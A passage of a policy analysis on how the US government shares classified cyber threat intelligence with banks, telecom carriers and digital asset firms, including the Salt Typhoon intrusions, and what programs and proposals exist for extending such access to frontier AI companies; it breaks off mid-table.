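On April 9, 2026, the U.S. Treasury began sharing threat information with digital asset firms, which provide services for cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. These firms can now receive "the same actionable cybersecurity information" that the department regularly shares with traditional financial institutions, according to its announcement, *Treasury Launches Cybersecurity Information Sharing Initiative for the Digital Asset Industry*. The service is free, but firms have to meet criteria that the announcement did not list.

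The offer appears to cover only the lowest tier. The Treasury didn't mention clearances, the T-Suite or the Cyber Command partnership. Admitting an industry at this tier costs the department little, because it already produces the notices and only has to send them to more firms. The main drawback is a greater risk of leaks. The Treasury restricts most of its notices to the recipient's own organization and clients, which may be why it screens applicants.

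The Treasury acted on a recommendation from the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets. Luke Pettit, the assistant secretary responsible for the infrastructure office, justified the decision by calling the firms "an increasingly important part of the U.S. financial sector". This was easy to argue because the department's January 2025 plan had already counted institutions that hold digital assets for customers as part of the sector. An industry without a sector agency would have a harder time making its case, because no department has the job of deciding that it belongs.

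It is too early to judge how well the arrangement works, and the Treasury hasn't published the number of firms that have joined. But the arrangement does show that an industry can start receiving unclassified warnings before anyone decides whether its staff should have clearances.

### Did money and a close regulator help the banks?

A plausible explanation for the banks' success is that a few large firms could pay for cleared teams and a regulator already supervised the industry closely. The evidence is stronger for the first factor than the second, though neither explains everything.

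It is also unclear whether banks did better than other industries. They had good access, with more than 250 clearances by 2012, whereas a grid exercise five years later showed that utilities had too few cleared people. But DHS doesn't publish its clearances by sector, so the two industries can't be compared directly. There is even less evidence that banks' access reduced intrusions.

A bank's size clearly affected its access. Curry said in 2013 that the largest banks could each have several hundred employees working on cybersecurity, while community banks often lacked the expertise to find weaknesses themselves. Agencies chose 16 capable institutions for the espionage pilot, and Cyber Command accepts only the eight largest and most connected banks.

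However, these firms' money could mainly buy the ability to use intelligence. The government pays for background investigations and decides who passes. Clancy also described problems that money alone couldn't fix. DTCC could hire veterans with clearances but couldn't stop the clearances from lapsing, and firms without government contracts couldn't get classified facilities accredited.

Small firms also shared the cost through FS-ISAC, which had 68 members in 2004, more than 4,200 by 2012 and about 4,600 in the United States alone by January 2025. Its cleared representatives at the DHS operations center worked on behalf of all members, so a credit union could benefit without employing anyone with a clearance. The "few large firms" explanation is therefore incomplete, although FS-ISAC began mostly with larger firms and still depends on members' fees and sponsors.

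The OCC helped mainly by bringing people together. It knew which banks and service providers to invite, could reach hundreds of community banks at once, and could press boards to take threats seriously. But Curry acknowledged that much of the responsibility for assessing the threats lay with DHS, the FBI and the National Security Agency. A less regulated industry could get the same intelligence if another office invited its companies.

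The electricity sector gives a stronger reason to doubt the regulatory explanation. Utilities also have a close regulator in NERC, which even runs their information-sharing center, yet they still reported a shortage of clearances in 2017, so having a close regulator isn't enough to produce good access.

Regulation can also discourage companies from giving information to the government. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse. FS-ISAC tries to limit this problem by treating a bank's duty to notify authorities of an incident as separate from the intelligence its members share with one another. Classified briefings don't raise the same problem, because a bank can hear one without admitting anything.

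## Telecommunications: cleared carriers and joint centers

Telephone companies were working with the government on national security decades before banks and utilities began asking for clearances. Officials wanted a telephone network that would keep working in a nuclear war, so they brought in carrier executives as advisers and gave them access to secrets. Few people at the time thought of the carriers as targets for foreign hackers.

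The industry's long experience with classified intelligence makes it a hard test of what access can achieve. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several large carriers, probably a year or more earlier. The victims included companies with some of the best access to classified intelligence in the private sector.

### A committee of telecom executives

President Reagan created the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) in September 1982. Executive Order 12382 (White House, 1982) allowed the president to appoint up to 30 members with expertise in telecommunications. In July 1983, all 29 members were senior executives of major corporations, according to the Reagan Library (1983). They held their second meeting that month at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based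 missiles.

The government's communications proved inadequate during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The next year it created the National Communications System to coordinate federal agencies' networks, according to a later NSTAC report. In 1982 AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, agreed with the Justice Department to break itself up. Officials who had planned mainly with one company would soon need help from several competitors. NSTAC's official history, *The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee* (2002), lists the agreement and the committee's creation in the same part of its timeline. It doesn't state that one caused the other, but the connection is plausible.

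Members need a much higher clearance than DHS normally sponsors. NSTAC's *President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee Bylaws* (2023) require every member to be cleared for Top Secret and SCI. DHS sponsors new members who lack that clearance, and a member who fails to get it may lose the seat. The seat belongs to the person instead of the company, so an executive who changes employers doesn't automatically lose it, but she also can't send a deputy to meetings.

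The bylaws make the committee a poor channel for urgent warnings. They require only one meeting a year, and CISA must announce a closed session in the Federal Register at least 15 days in advance. Members must keep nonpublic information confidential and may not use it for their company's gain. The second restriction seems aimed at executives who would use their seat to win business, and protecting a network from spies probably doesn't count as gain.

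The committee's own successes took years. It recommended in 1995 that emergency officials get priority on mobile networks, and the service started in May 2002, in Washington and New York. That pace may be acceptable for national planning, but it is too slow for a company with an intruder on its network.

### The National Coordinating Center

The committee also recommended a permanent organization in which carrier and government staff would work side by side. The National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications opened on January 3, 1984, two days after AT&T's breakup took effect. Reagan signed Executive Order 12472 on April 3, according to the National Communications System, so the order probably gave formal authority to a center that was already running. IT Law Wiki's *National Coordinating Center for Communications*, which ties the Center to the breakup, credits the order with creating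 it. The 2010 order on private-sector clearances also seems to have given formal authority to an existing program, the one at DHS.

The Center's main job was to restore service in an emergency. If a fire destroyed a telephone exchange, for example, the carriers' representatives could work out which company had spare lines, while officials arranged for repair crews to get past police barriers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Center's members relied on their existing relationships to restore service around the damaged sites.

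The work expanded to hacking in 1991, when the committee formed the Network Security Information Exchange, in which company and government representatives discussed intrusions, vulnerabilities and countermeasures. The committee's own official history, written for its 20th anniversary, calls the exchange one of the most effective forums of its kind. In January 2000 the Center also became the telecom industry's ISAC, after the committee argued that the Center was already doing that job.

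NSTAC reported that the Center included 53 companies and 24 government agencies by March 2010. Only 14 of those companies had someone on the advisory committee, so a company could take part in the Center's daily work without having an executive who advised the president. The official history doesn't specify what clearances the carriers' representatives needed. Some discussions of foreign hackers presumably involved secret information, though cable repairs rarely do.

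The Center is also a limited precedent for protecting companies from espionage, because it was set up to repair outages. Spies who want to listen to telephone calls need the network to keep working, so a successful intrusion may not cause an outage.

### What remains of both bodies in 2026

The committee still exists legally, but it is unclear how active it is. In January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory panels and invited them to reapply, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs*, an Ars Technica report reposted on the Kowatek blog, includes the telecom committee among those affected. Under the committee's bylaws, the president appoints its members and they serve at his pleasure, so a DHS memo may not have been enough to remove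 them.

President Trump later extended the committee until September 30, 2027, through the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), but the extension doesn't fill any seats. The committee could also lose the staff support it gets from CISA. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reported that the administration's proposed fiscal 2027 budget included no money for CISA's "council management". That was only a proposal, and the category may not cover this committee.

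The Center later changed the last word of its name to "Communications" and joined the DHS operations center that CISA absorbed. No recent count of its members appears to be public, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2010 partnership remains.

### How Enhanced Cybersecurity Services worked

Carriers also took part in an attempt to use secrets on behalf of companies with no cleared staff. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services grew out of a pilot program that the Defense Department and DHS set up in May 2012 for defense companies. The 2013 executive order extended it to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) describes most of the process:

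1. A federal agency gives DHS an indicator, such as the name of a website that foreign hackers use to control infected computers.
2. DHS analysts check by hand whether the indicator is useful and whether it contains private information.
3. DHS sends it over a classified link to an accredited service provider, such as AT&T. In 2014 providers received 50 to 60 indicators three times a week.
4. The provider loads the indicator into a secure system that handles its customers' traffic.
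5. If a customer's computer tries to reach the website, the provider blocks the connection. It can also filter malicious email in the same way.

The customer gets the protection without seeing the indicator. By 2016 providers also offered a service that examined records of network traffic for signs of an intrusion. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) says the service alerted customers but did not block anything. With the electricity industry's sensors, data goes in the opposite direction, from companies to the government.

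Providers had to meet demanding conditions because the indicators could be classified as high as Top Secret/SCI. DHS vetted their premises and staff, assessed their systems and decided whether to accept the remaining risk. The process could take eight months. A critical infrastructure company could instead receive the indicators itself, for use only on its own network, but it had to meet the same requirements.

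Few organizations joined at first. By March 2014 the program had reached only the defense, energy and communications sectors, and by May it had 40 participating organizations. It had two working providers, and DHS had added none since taking over from the Defense Department in February 2013. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or receive the indicators directly, but most lacked the necessary security.

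One of the two providers also told the DHS Office of Inspector General that many indicators were repetitive or badly formatted, and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. This was one company's opinion, but the auditors found that DHS couldn't check whether the indicators were accurate or unique to the program. If the provider was right, companies were spending months on accreditation to receive a feed they could largely have assembled from public sources. DHS accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations and installed a classified system for managing indicators in May 2014.

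The program later opened to every US organization, public or private. By 2016 four providers were accredited: AT&T, CenturyLink, Lockheed Martin and Verizon, according to DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*. In May 2021 CISA listed AT&T, Viasat and Lumen (formerly CenturyLink). Three providers after eight years is not many for a program intended to serve the whole economy, though each could protect many customers. No count of customers after 2014 appears to be public.

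CISA closed the program in December 2023 because of its cost and has since archived the *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* page. The method may still work, since a provider can block a secret address for thousands of customers at once, which no cleared executive can do. But it is only worth the expense if the government regularly has indicators that security companies haven't found themselves.

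### Which arrangements need a classified contract?

Large carriers also sell classified services to the government, so some of their employees hold clearances as contractors. Public statistics don't separate these clearances from those held for the carriers' own protection.

Telecom companies and defense contractors have long overlapped. Three of the advisory committee's first 13 chairs ran the defense contractors Martin Marietta, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. Some of the companies given "telecom" access therefore already had cleared staff, secure rooms and security officers.

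| Role | What it required | Open to a firm without classified contracts? |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the advisory committee | A presidential appointment and a Top Secret/SCI clearance | Yes. DHS sponsors the clearance |
| Participant in the National Coordinating Center | A company representative; clearance rules unclear | Probably, at least for unclassified work |
| Provider of Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | Cleared staff, secure premises and approved systems | In principle, but hard to achieve |
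| Customer of Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | An arrangement with a provider | Yes, until the program closed |

The committee seat is the part of this precedent that a company without classified contracts could use most easily, because the clearance depends on the member's role as an adviser. But there are at most 30 seats nationwide, and each gives access to only one executive. The provider's role is the hardest to copy because a newcomer would have had to build secure facilities for a program that might not last, while a carrier that already did classified work could presumably adapt what it had.

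### Salt Typhoon in at least nine carriers

The Chinese group Salt Typhoon probably began breaking into carriers in 2022 or 2023. A senior official said in early December 2024 that the operation had been under way for "upwards of two years", according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported an estimate of at least a year or two.

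The Wall Street Journal made the intrusions public in early October 2024. In November, Nextgov's *White House convened telecom leaders as details of Chinese espionage hack unfold* (2024) named AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile among the victims. The White House counted at least eight affected US carriers on December 4, and Fortune (2024) reported on December 27 that a ninth had been confirmed. Politico's estimate of about 80 providers is higher because it included foreign companies.

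The hackers obtained call records for many Americans and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, according to Nextgov's *Intelligence community briefed Congress on Chinese telecom intrusions* (2024). Access to those systems could help China learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The hackers also took the calls and texts of a few carefully chosen people. Officials said in early December that they didn't believe the hackers had reached any classified communications.

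The public record doesn't fully explain how each carrier discovered the intruders. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that her agency had first noticed the hackers on federal networks, before it understood that they were part of the same campaign. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said that the ninth victim came to light after the government gave companies guidance on hunting for the hackers. So at least one large carrier apparently didn't know about its intrusion until well after the story was public.

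Some of the security failings were basic. Neuberger said that at one carrier the hackers had taken over a single administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers. In August 2025 US agencies and their foreign partners reported that the group had been very successful at exploiting publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that they had not seen it use previously unknown ones. A carrier doesn't need a clearance to fix publicly known flaws or to limit what one account can do.

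### Why access did not keep the hackers out

The victims had good access to classified information by the standards of other industries. AT&T and Lumen were still accredited to receive classified indicators in 2021, and Verizon had been in 2016. If the hackers got in during 2022, they were inside some carriers for about a year while the government was still sending such indicators to the industry. CISA's *NSTAC Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a senior adviser at Lumen as the advisory committee's vice chair in November 2024. Committee members had also been offered classified threat briefings for years, including one at the Top Secret level announced in the Federal Register's *The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee* (2017).

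This is good evidence that cleared staff and classified indicators are not enough to protect a company, but much weaker evidence that they are useless. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services was meant to protect providers' customers, and it isn't clear whether the carriers could use the same indicators to search their own networks. An indicator also works only if an agency has already discovered the address or file it identifies. If the agencies didn't know about the campaign in 2022, they had nothing to tell a cleared executive about it.

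Comparing carriers with and without clearances wouldn't easily show whether clearances help prevent intrusions. The largest carriers are the most likely to have cleared staff, but they are also attractive targets because they handle the most calls and wiretap requests. They might therefore suffer more intrusions than small carriers even if clearances helped them.

### Did cleared access help the response?

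Officials used their existing relationships with carriers once they knew about the hackers. The Federal Register's *National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee* (2024) shows that the committee was due to receive a Top Secret/SCI briefing from senior intelligence officials on threats to communications, during part of a closed session on November 14, 2024. The notice doesn't mention Salt Typhoon, but the briefing probably covered it, since the story had broken six weeks earlier.

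Eight days later, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Neuberger met telecom executives to "share intelligence" and hear how the government could help, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Executives* (2024). The White House also set up a group of federal agencies that met daily to investigate the campaign and help carriers respond. Executives who already held clearances could hear secret details immediately, while the banks' executives had needed one-day clearances from the FBI in 2013.

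It is harder to show that the secret details made a difference. The White House didn't disclose whether the intelligence at the November 22 meeting was classified, or what the executives did with it. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, was worried that "the barn door is still wide open", according to West Hawaii Today's *Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned*. By then the carriers had to get the hackers out of large, complicated networks, and most of the people doing that work were probably engineers.

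On December 3 the government published the advice best suited to those engineers, technical recommendations on encryption, centralization and monitoring that any carrier could follow. Classified briefings may have persuaded executives to spend more money or move faster, as the banks' espionage pilot seems to have done, but no carrier has published comparable evidence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that examined major cyber incidents, was investigating Salt Typhoon when DHS dismissed its members in January 2025. Freelance reporter Eric Geller quoted an anonymous source calling the investigation "dead". The board might have established when the hackers entered each carrier, when a federal agency first had evidence of the intrusion, and when someone told the company. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether the government failed to pass on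 a useful warning or the carriers received one and didn't act.

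## What AI companies have and what is proposed for them

Frontier AI companies have hired former intelligence officials and closed off parts of their offices, and several have agreed to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. These measures may help against spies, but none of them entitles a company to hear what the government knows about the spies targeting it. Someone at the company needs both a current clearance and a need-to-know to receive that information.

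The White House issued two directives on AI and national security in June 2026. Only the second mentions sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, and it does not require agencies to do it. Companies and researchers have proposed more ambitious arrangements.

### Former officials and restricted offices

Much of what outsiders know about the companies' security hiring comes from a Financial Times investigation published on November 24, 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarized it the same day. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching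 its own staff. Its council of outside national security advisers, created in 2025, includes David Cohen, who served two terms as the CIA's deputy director, and Roy Blunt, a former senator.

OpenAI also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the companies' plans, so these details are less certain than the named appointments.

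Anthropic gave some of its reasons in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares in November 2026. It told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, and that state-backed actors might pressure employees. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but the fake applicants are more persuasive evidence because Anthropic said they had already applied.

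### Why a former official is not a cleared one

A former CIA officer knows how foreign intelligence services recruit people and which warning signs to look for. She may also know which office to call and how to word a request so that someone answers it. But her knowledge of particular operations goes out of date after she leaves, and she can't look up whether an agency has a file on a suspicious job applicant. She is also still bound by her nondisclosure agreement, so she can't tell colleagues the secrets she remembers.

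A former official's access usually ends with the government job, as it did for the military veterans whom DTCC hired. Some former officials keep a clearance, for example because they still advise an agency, and Nakasone or Cohen may be among them. Neither man's position at an AI company would give him a clearance. Even with one, he could see a report about spies at the company only if he also had a need-to-know.

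OpenAI could build a restricted office as secure as a SCIF, but its staff couldn't discuss SCI there until the government accredited it.

It is unclear how many people at AI companies hold current clearances, since the inspectors general don't break down their totals by company.

### What classified contracts add

By early May 2026, seven AI companies had agreed to deploy their technology on the Defense Department's classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Employees who install and maintain models on those networks presumably need clearances, but only for the contract work. An engineer who adapts a model to analyze satellite images may need to see secret images, but that doesn't give her a need-to-know about hackers in her employer's own network. The contract does make it easier for the agency to warn the company about them,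 because the agency has someone there it can lawfully call.

Contracts can also qualify a company for programs that warn defense suppliers about hackers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, describes two of these. One is a Defense Department program that exchanges classified and unclassified threat information with contractors. The other is the NSA's AI Security Center, which gives defense companies threat intelligence and tests their networks. An industry expert told the RAND team that Microsoft and Google already took part in classified intelligence-sharing, while newer AI companies may lack the infrastructure to handle classified data.

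A company's access may therefore depend more on its other business with the government than on how much a foreign state wants its models. Anthropic, the clearest example, was absent from the Pentagon's announcement, and Reuters reported that it was in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its AI. In April 2026 a federal appeals court had declined to block the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to Newsmax (2026). Foreign spies would have at least as much reason to steal its models during such a dispute.

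The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The newest agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements are reportedly meant to help the government learn about the models. Testing a model in a classified environment doesn't give its developer access to secrets about foreign spies.

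### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. One of its aims is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries," but it doesn't require any agency to warn AI companies about such theft or to sponsor their staff for clearances.

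The order mainly concerns what powerful models could do to other people's computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

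Developers can choose whether to cooperate, and the order rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory licensing system. A developer that cooperates can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure

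The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Of the order's provisions, this is the most likely to bring classified information to an AI company, and it could give an agency a reason to clear a few of the company's researchers. But an assessment of how well the company's model can break into networks wouldn't identify who is trying to break into the company.

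The trusted partners receive models instead of intelligence. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies were eager to join the program but that people outside the administration found it confusing.

### How GOLD EAGLE works

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, flaws that hackers can use to break into computers. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with companies that volunteer. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, the White House said it had built the clearinghouse with "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies".

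AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can sort through them, and several companies may report the same one. GOLD EAGLE collects the reports, removes duplicates and identifies the most urgent flaws. It sends some of them to an older system at Carnegie Mellon University, where coordinators work with the software makers on a fix before anyone publishes the details. CISA already used that system for its own disclosure program.

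An AI company can help by using its models to find software flaws. It can also benefit, since a patch for a widely used program protects its network along with everyone else's. But the company doesn't learn from the patch whether a foreign intelligence service has already used the flaw against it. None of GOLD EAGLE's announced functions involves giving AI companies classified reports about threats to themselves.

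When the Mondaq alert appeared, the government hadn't issued guidance on how companies could join or how it would keep their information confidential. The alert advised companies to consider whether regulators might use what they submit. The main legal protections for sharing such information come from the 2015 Sharing Act, which Congress has extended only temporarily.

### The June memorandum

A second directive, signed three days after the executive order, comes closer to what the companies want. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by October 3. The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against "distillation", in which a rival trains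 its own model on another model's outputs.

The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet employees, testing defenses together and making data centers more secure. Agencies may also give AI companies technical support similar to what they give defense contractors. These provisions are a plausible basis for classified briefings, but the memorandum doesn't mention clearances for company staff or require any of the intelligence to be classified. An agency could comply by sharing unclassified warnings. The memorandum also doesn't require agencies to announce the partnerships, so outsiders may not find out which companies have one.

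The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is not on the list of agencies responsible for these partnerships, even though it runs the Private Sector Clearance Program. The listed agencies would need to sponsor company staff for clearances themselves or ask DHS to do it.

The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason. The White House thus anticipated that the government might want to keep exchanging threat intelligence with a company it no longer wanted as a supplier.

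### The August talks

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), published by Defense One, reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures in early August. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while technology companies suggested ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. Government Executive republished the story two days later as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. That version described a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, and said many of the details were confidential.

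The story appeared on August 5, four days after the executive order's deadline for the framework on early access to models. The talks may well have been part of the work on that framework. They were reportedly about the safety of the models, which is a different problem from protecting the companies against spies. Officials may also have briefed executives on foreign threats, but the public descriptions of the talks don't mention it.

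### Four proposals

Anthropic asked for more access in March 2025, in its submission to the White House on a planned national AI strategy. According to Mitch and colleagues, it wanted classified and unclassified channels for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies", and faster clearances for AI industry professionals. The wording of the first request suggests regular exchanges rather than occasional briefings.

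Three proposals from researchers give more detail. The RAND team's model of self-regulation with government help includes intelligence-sharing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends low-cost measures that agencies could take without waiting for comprehensive legislation. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center. Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, used to direct the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

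| Proposal | Sponsor or lead agency | Recipients | Facilities | Precedents cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intelligence agencies would share; RAND mentions no sponsor for clearances | AI industry professionals | Classified and unclassified channels | RAND mentions none |
| CSET | The NSA and CAISI would explore the options; no clearance sponsor | AI companies, perhaps through an industry body | None requested | ISACs and CISA's existing partnership with industry |
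| RAND | One lead agency, possibly CISA or the NSA | Vetted staff, or security teams using declassified versions | SCIFs for cleared staff | The information technology ISAC; government screening of port and chemical workers |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | The center would manage clearances; its home agency is undecided | A small group of cleared US citizens, plus others for single briefings | Secure rooms, communications and computers | The National Counterterrorism Center |

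### CSET's case for unclassified help

CSET argues that China could currently steal the most advanced American models and quickly adapt them to its own purposes. It thinks protecting a model against a capable state could take years, because the company must also keep the model available to many untrusted users. It therefore wants the NSA and CAISI to start exploring the options now.

CSET's proposal depends less on secrets than the others do. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share with companies, but points out that agencies can still share what they have learned from running secure facilities. For example, an AI company could copy a procedure for controlling access to a server room without learning which foreign intelligence service made it necessary.

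CSET suggests several existing bodies through which agencies could work with AI companies. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which officials and companies plan defenses against hackers, has already held exercises on AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could be the agencies' point of contact. A more ambitious step would be to create an ISAC for AI, which a group of senators had also suggested.

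### RAND's model of voluntary help

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security at AI companies. Three involve common standards with some form of enforcement. In the fourth, companies regulate themselves and agencies offer help to those that want it. The study rates this option lowest for security because it would improve protection only in particular areas and only at companies that cooperate. However, it puts the least burden on the industry.

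The study recommends that companies first tell the government what information they need. An industry interviewee complained that agencies shared too many technical details that companies could find for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. Companies were also confused by the number of agencies contacting them, so the study recommends that one agency lead. According to the study's notes, OpenAI had suggested CAISI, but Mitch and colleagues think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work based on intelligence.

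They illustrate the arrangement with a phishing campaign, in which hackers send AI company employees deceptive emails:

1. The intelligence agencies write a declassified version of what they know about the campaign.
2. The lead agency sends it to the companies' security teams.
3. The teams search their networks and report what they find, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and passes the results to the intelligence agencies.
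5. Companies that found signs of the campaign get more details.

Nobody at the companies needs a clearance for the first four steps. At the fifth, the extra details may be classified, so a cleared employee could be useful. According to the study, clearances allow closer collaboration but restrict what employees can tell their colleagues, and cleared staff would need access to a SCIF.

The study also proposes using clearances to check whether employees can be trusted. The government could investigate researchers in sensitive jobs and clear those who pass, even if they don't work on a federal contract. DHS may already have the legal power to sponsor such people for threat briefings. But a clearance granted mainly as a background check wouldn't by itself give the researcher access to any intelligence.

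Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who normally can't get a clearance. The study therefore suggests a narrower check, for instance for ties to foreign intelligence services, after which the company would decide about the person itself. This would need new legal authority. In a simpler version, the government would compare names with security databases, as it does for port workers and used to do for chemical plant workers. The chemical program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But database checks can flag innocent people and would probably miss a spy no agency had noticed yet.

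### The AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman's proposal followed a confrontation between Anthropic and the government. On June 12, 2026, officials forced the company to withdraw two models over security concerns, and it restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement. Hersman argues that both sides improvised the rules because they lacked shared facts and a regular way to exchange sensitive information.

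Her main concern is that hostile states or terrorists could use AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The center would start with biological risks. Government analysts would tell companies how such groups try to acquire dangerous capabilities, and companies would use this to design better safeguards. In return, companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and evidence that foreign states were targeting them. The companies wouldn't hand over identifiable user records or proprietary information.

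The center would thus deal mainly with misuse of a company's models, though Hersman's design could also help counter espionage against the company. The two threats overlap only partly. A biologist at an AI company may need to know which techniques a weapons program is pursuing, while network security staff need to know which servers the same country's hackers use.

She doesn't expect many employees to get clearances. She writes that clearing private-sector staff will remain slow and that sharing secrets widely within companies that employ foreign nationals would be neither realistic nor appropriate. A small group would have lasting access, while others would be "read on" once for a particular subject, much as the FBI cleared bankers for a day in 2013. Everyone else would depend on declassified versions and on agencies lowering the classification of reports after a set time.

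Hersman's chosen precedent, the National Counterterrorism Center, is a government body that combines intelligence from several agencies. It offers a model for secure facilities, legal oversight and protection of information about Americans. The AI center she proposes would differ by including companies in its governance. She also wants rules that stop regulators and police from using shared information to punish the companies that provide it.

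Others have suggested less detailed versions of the same idea. Hersman cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants a federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks, and the Center for a New American Security, which wants more information sharing with the industry. In Congress, a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act called for an "AI Security Playbook" covering subjects such as model theft, insider threats and clearance decisions, according to ClearanceJobs. The playbook could advise agencies on whom to clear, but it wouldn't grant clearances itself.

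### CLASS ACT and the mobile SCIFs

In September 2026 the Defense Department announced two programs that address practical obstacles to classified work. A company usually needs a classified contract to get a facility clearance, but it may need to see classified information before it can offer anything worth a contract. On September 24 the department's Defense Innovation Unit opened a 36-month pilot called Classified Access to Address Critical Technology, or CLASS ACT. It lets the department sponsor selected companies for a Top Secret facility clearance before they have a classified contract.

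The first round was for makers of equipment that detects or stops drones and other uncrewed craft at sea. A law-firm summary on Mondaq lists the main conditions. An applicant needed at least $10 million in equity funding, $2 million in annual revenue, and key managers who were US citizens. It couldn't have money from hostile countries or have held a facility clearance before. The last condition would exclude any AI company that already has a clearance for its defense work.

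Later rounds will cover other technologies, and AI could be one of them. But the program exists so that companies can learn about the military's problems and adapt their products. A cleared AI company might learn why the Navy needs better target recognition, but not that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the company's engineers.

The other program, the Secure Space Network, will provide about 50 mobile SCIFs around the country. The department announced it on September 3 and plans to place the units at military bases and sites that help companies become defense suppliers. Building a SCIF is expensive, so a smaller supplier could save a lot of money by using a mobile one. According to another law-firm summary on Mondaq, it is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them.

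A company still needs a facility clearance to do classified work in a mobile SCIF, and its employees need personal clearances. An AI company with cleared staff but no secure room could benefit from one if the department let the company use it for something other than a defense contract.

An AI company that qualified for both programs might still receive no threat briefings. It would have a Top Secret facility clearance and a nearby room where its staff could read SCI once they had the special approval. But neither program requires an agency to search its own reports for threats to the company and tell the company's security staff what it finds.

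## Which lessons carry over to AI companies

Lessons from utilities, banks and carriers apply to AI companies only where the same causes are at work. For example, the banks' espionage pilot of 2010 and 2011 seems to have worked because the chosen banks had security teams that could search their networks for what the government sent them. A large AI company also has such a team, so the pilot is a fair guide. The carriers' National Coordinating Center is a poorer guide because it worked by having carriers lend each other spare lines after a fire, and no competitor can lend an AI company anything that undoes the theft of its model.

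### Six features compared

| Feature | Electricity | Banking | Telecommunications | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector agency | Energy | Treasury | Homeland Security | None |
| Number of firms | About 3,000 | Thousands, eight of them far more important than the rest | Many, with a few national carriers | Perhaps six to ten |
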